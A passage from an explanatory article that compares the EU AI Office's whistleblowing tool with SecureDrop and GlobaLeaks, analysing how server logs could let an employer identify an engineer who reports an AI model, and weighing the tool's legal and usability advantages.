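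With GlobaLeaks over Tor, the logs are just as unhelpful to the attacker. The database gives him more to work with, because it includes the recipients' encrypted keys. Guessing the engineer's receipt is impractical, but he might guess a recipient's password if it is weak, and then read the report. If the report mentions details that only the engineer knew, he could identify her.

The AI Office's tool gives a different result if she used an ordinary browser and the host kept its logs for the month. The log then contains her home address on the internet, the time and the amount of data she sent. Suppose it shows 300 visits that day, each lasting ten minutes and spread evenly over 16 hours. The average number of visitors on the site at any moment is

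300 × 10 / 960 ≈ 3.

The database may show that a new case arrived at 9.50. The attacker can then rule out nearly everyone who visited at another time, which leaves the engineer and about three others. Probably only one of the four sent 8 MB. Even if EQS kept its promise to store no addresses with the report, the attacker would still have linked the engineer's address to it.

He then has to turn the network address into a name. Her internet provider could do that for the police. If her employer obtained the log, it might not need the provider, because companies commonly record the addresses from which staff log in remotely. If the engineer had recently worked from home on the same connection, the company could look for the address in its own records. Home network addresses change from time to time, and some providers share one among many customers, so the match might be wrong or out of date.

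If EQS's description of the encryption is right, someone with access to the database would find only ciphertext and would need the AI Office's keys to read a source's report. But a company that wants to punish the source doesn't need to read the report once it knows that she sent 8 MB to a whistleblowing site.

This attack would fail if the host kept no logs or deleted them after a week, or if the engineer had used Tor Browser. With Tor Browser, she can get most of SecureDrop's network protection while using the AI Office's tool, if she knows she needs it. SecureDrop requires this protection, because its site won't open in an ordinary browser.

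### Reasons to choose the AI Office anyway

Unlike a newspaper, the AI Office can investigate breaches of the Act. PPC Land reports that the maximum fine for most infringements is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. A regulator is the more direct choice for an engineer who mainly wants someone to check the model and make the company fix it.

The AI Office has also promised to answer reports and to confirm receipt by a deadline. If it misses that deadline, the engineer knows that something has gone wrong and can try elsewhere. With a neglected SecureDrop, she has no deadline to go by. The Office's staff should also understand a technical report without consulting an outside expert, so fewer people would see it.

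The AI Office tool's confidentiality rules are stricter than those of other EU-level channels. According to AIWI, the AI Office voluntarily accepted the standard that the whistleblowing directive sets for national authorities, which no EU-level body had done before. EU officials also have a general duty of professional secrecy. Journalists may protect a source just as strongly, but their legal support for doing so depends heavily on the country.

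The AI Office's tool is much easier to use than SecureDrop. It requires no special software, and EQS says the newer platform works with screen readers and without a mouse.

SecureDrop and GlobaLeaks arguably lack features a regulator needs. *Beyond the Anonymous Inbox* (Wechta, Kutyłowski and colleagues, 2026) argues that to comply with the whistleblowing directive, a system must receive documents safely, accept reports only from entitled people, enforce deadlines and keep auditable records. According to the paper, existing tools usually meet only some of these requirements.

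The first of those requirements, a professional connection to a provider, is hard for the AI Office to check when a source is anonymous. Wechta and colleagues propose separating enrolment from reporting. A person would first establish that she is entitled to report, and later write under a pseudonym tied to that enrolment. Their scheme would also divide trust among several organisations, so that no single one had to be trusted with everything.

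This would require the engineer to take an extra step that leaves a record. The design also allows "controlled identity disclosure", which suggests that some of the organisations could find out who she is under certain conditions. She would then be a confidential source rather than an anonymous one, even though the recipients saw only a pseudonym. That might suit an ordinary workplace complaint, but someone with a leaked evaluation report would probably do better to stay unverified and let the document show that she had access to it.

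### A favourable assessment from an adviser

AIWI called the tool "excellent news" on the day it opened. It praised the anonymous two-way inbox, the small number of recipients and the written confidentiality policy, and hoped American regulators would copy them. One insider in its survey had wanted a dedicated channel where sharing information was clearly authorised.

AIWI disclosed that the AI Office had consulted it while drafting the tool's policies and public communications, and described its own role as limited to expert advice. AIWI therefore understands the policies better than most outsiders, but its praise is also less independent.

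AIWI's assessment is mainly about rules and is based on what the Commission had published by launch day. AIWI wrote that it "cannot verify these protections in practice". It described the platform as ISO-certified but did not discuss which machine encrypts a report or what the host logs. It also said the AI Office had yet to prove it could enforce the Act. An engineer can reasonably take the assessment as evidence that the AI Office wrote good policies, but would need other evidence about the software.

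The AI Office's tool has been in use for a year, but the Commission's page about it, last updated on 31 July 2026, doesn't give the number of reports received, the share that were anonymous or the number of investigations that followed. Barcelona publishes the number of reports and the anonymous share for its ethics mailbox every year. The AI Office could also safely publish a yearly total, unless it had received so few reports that a company could guess which one was about it.
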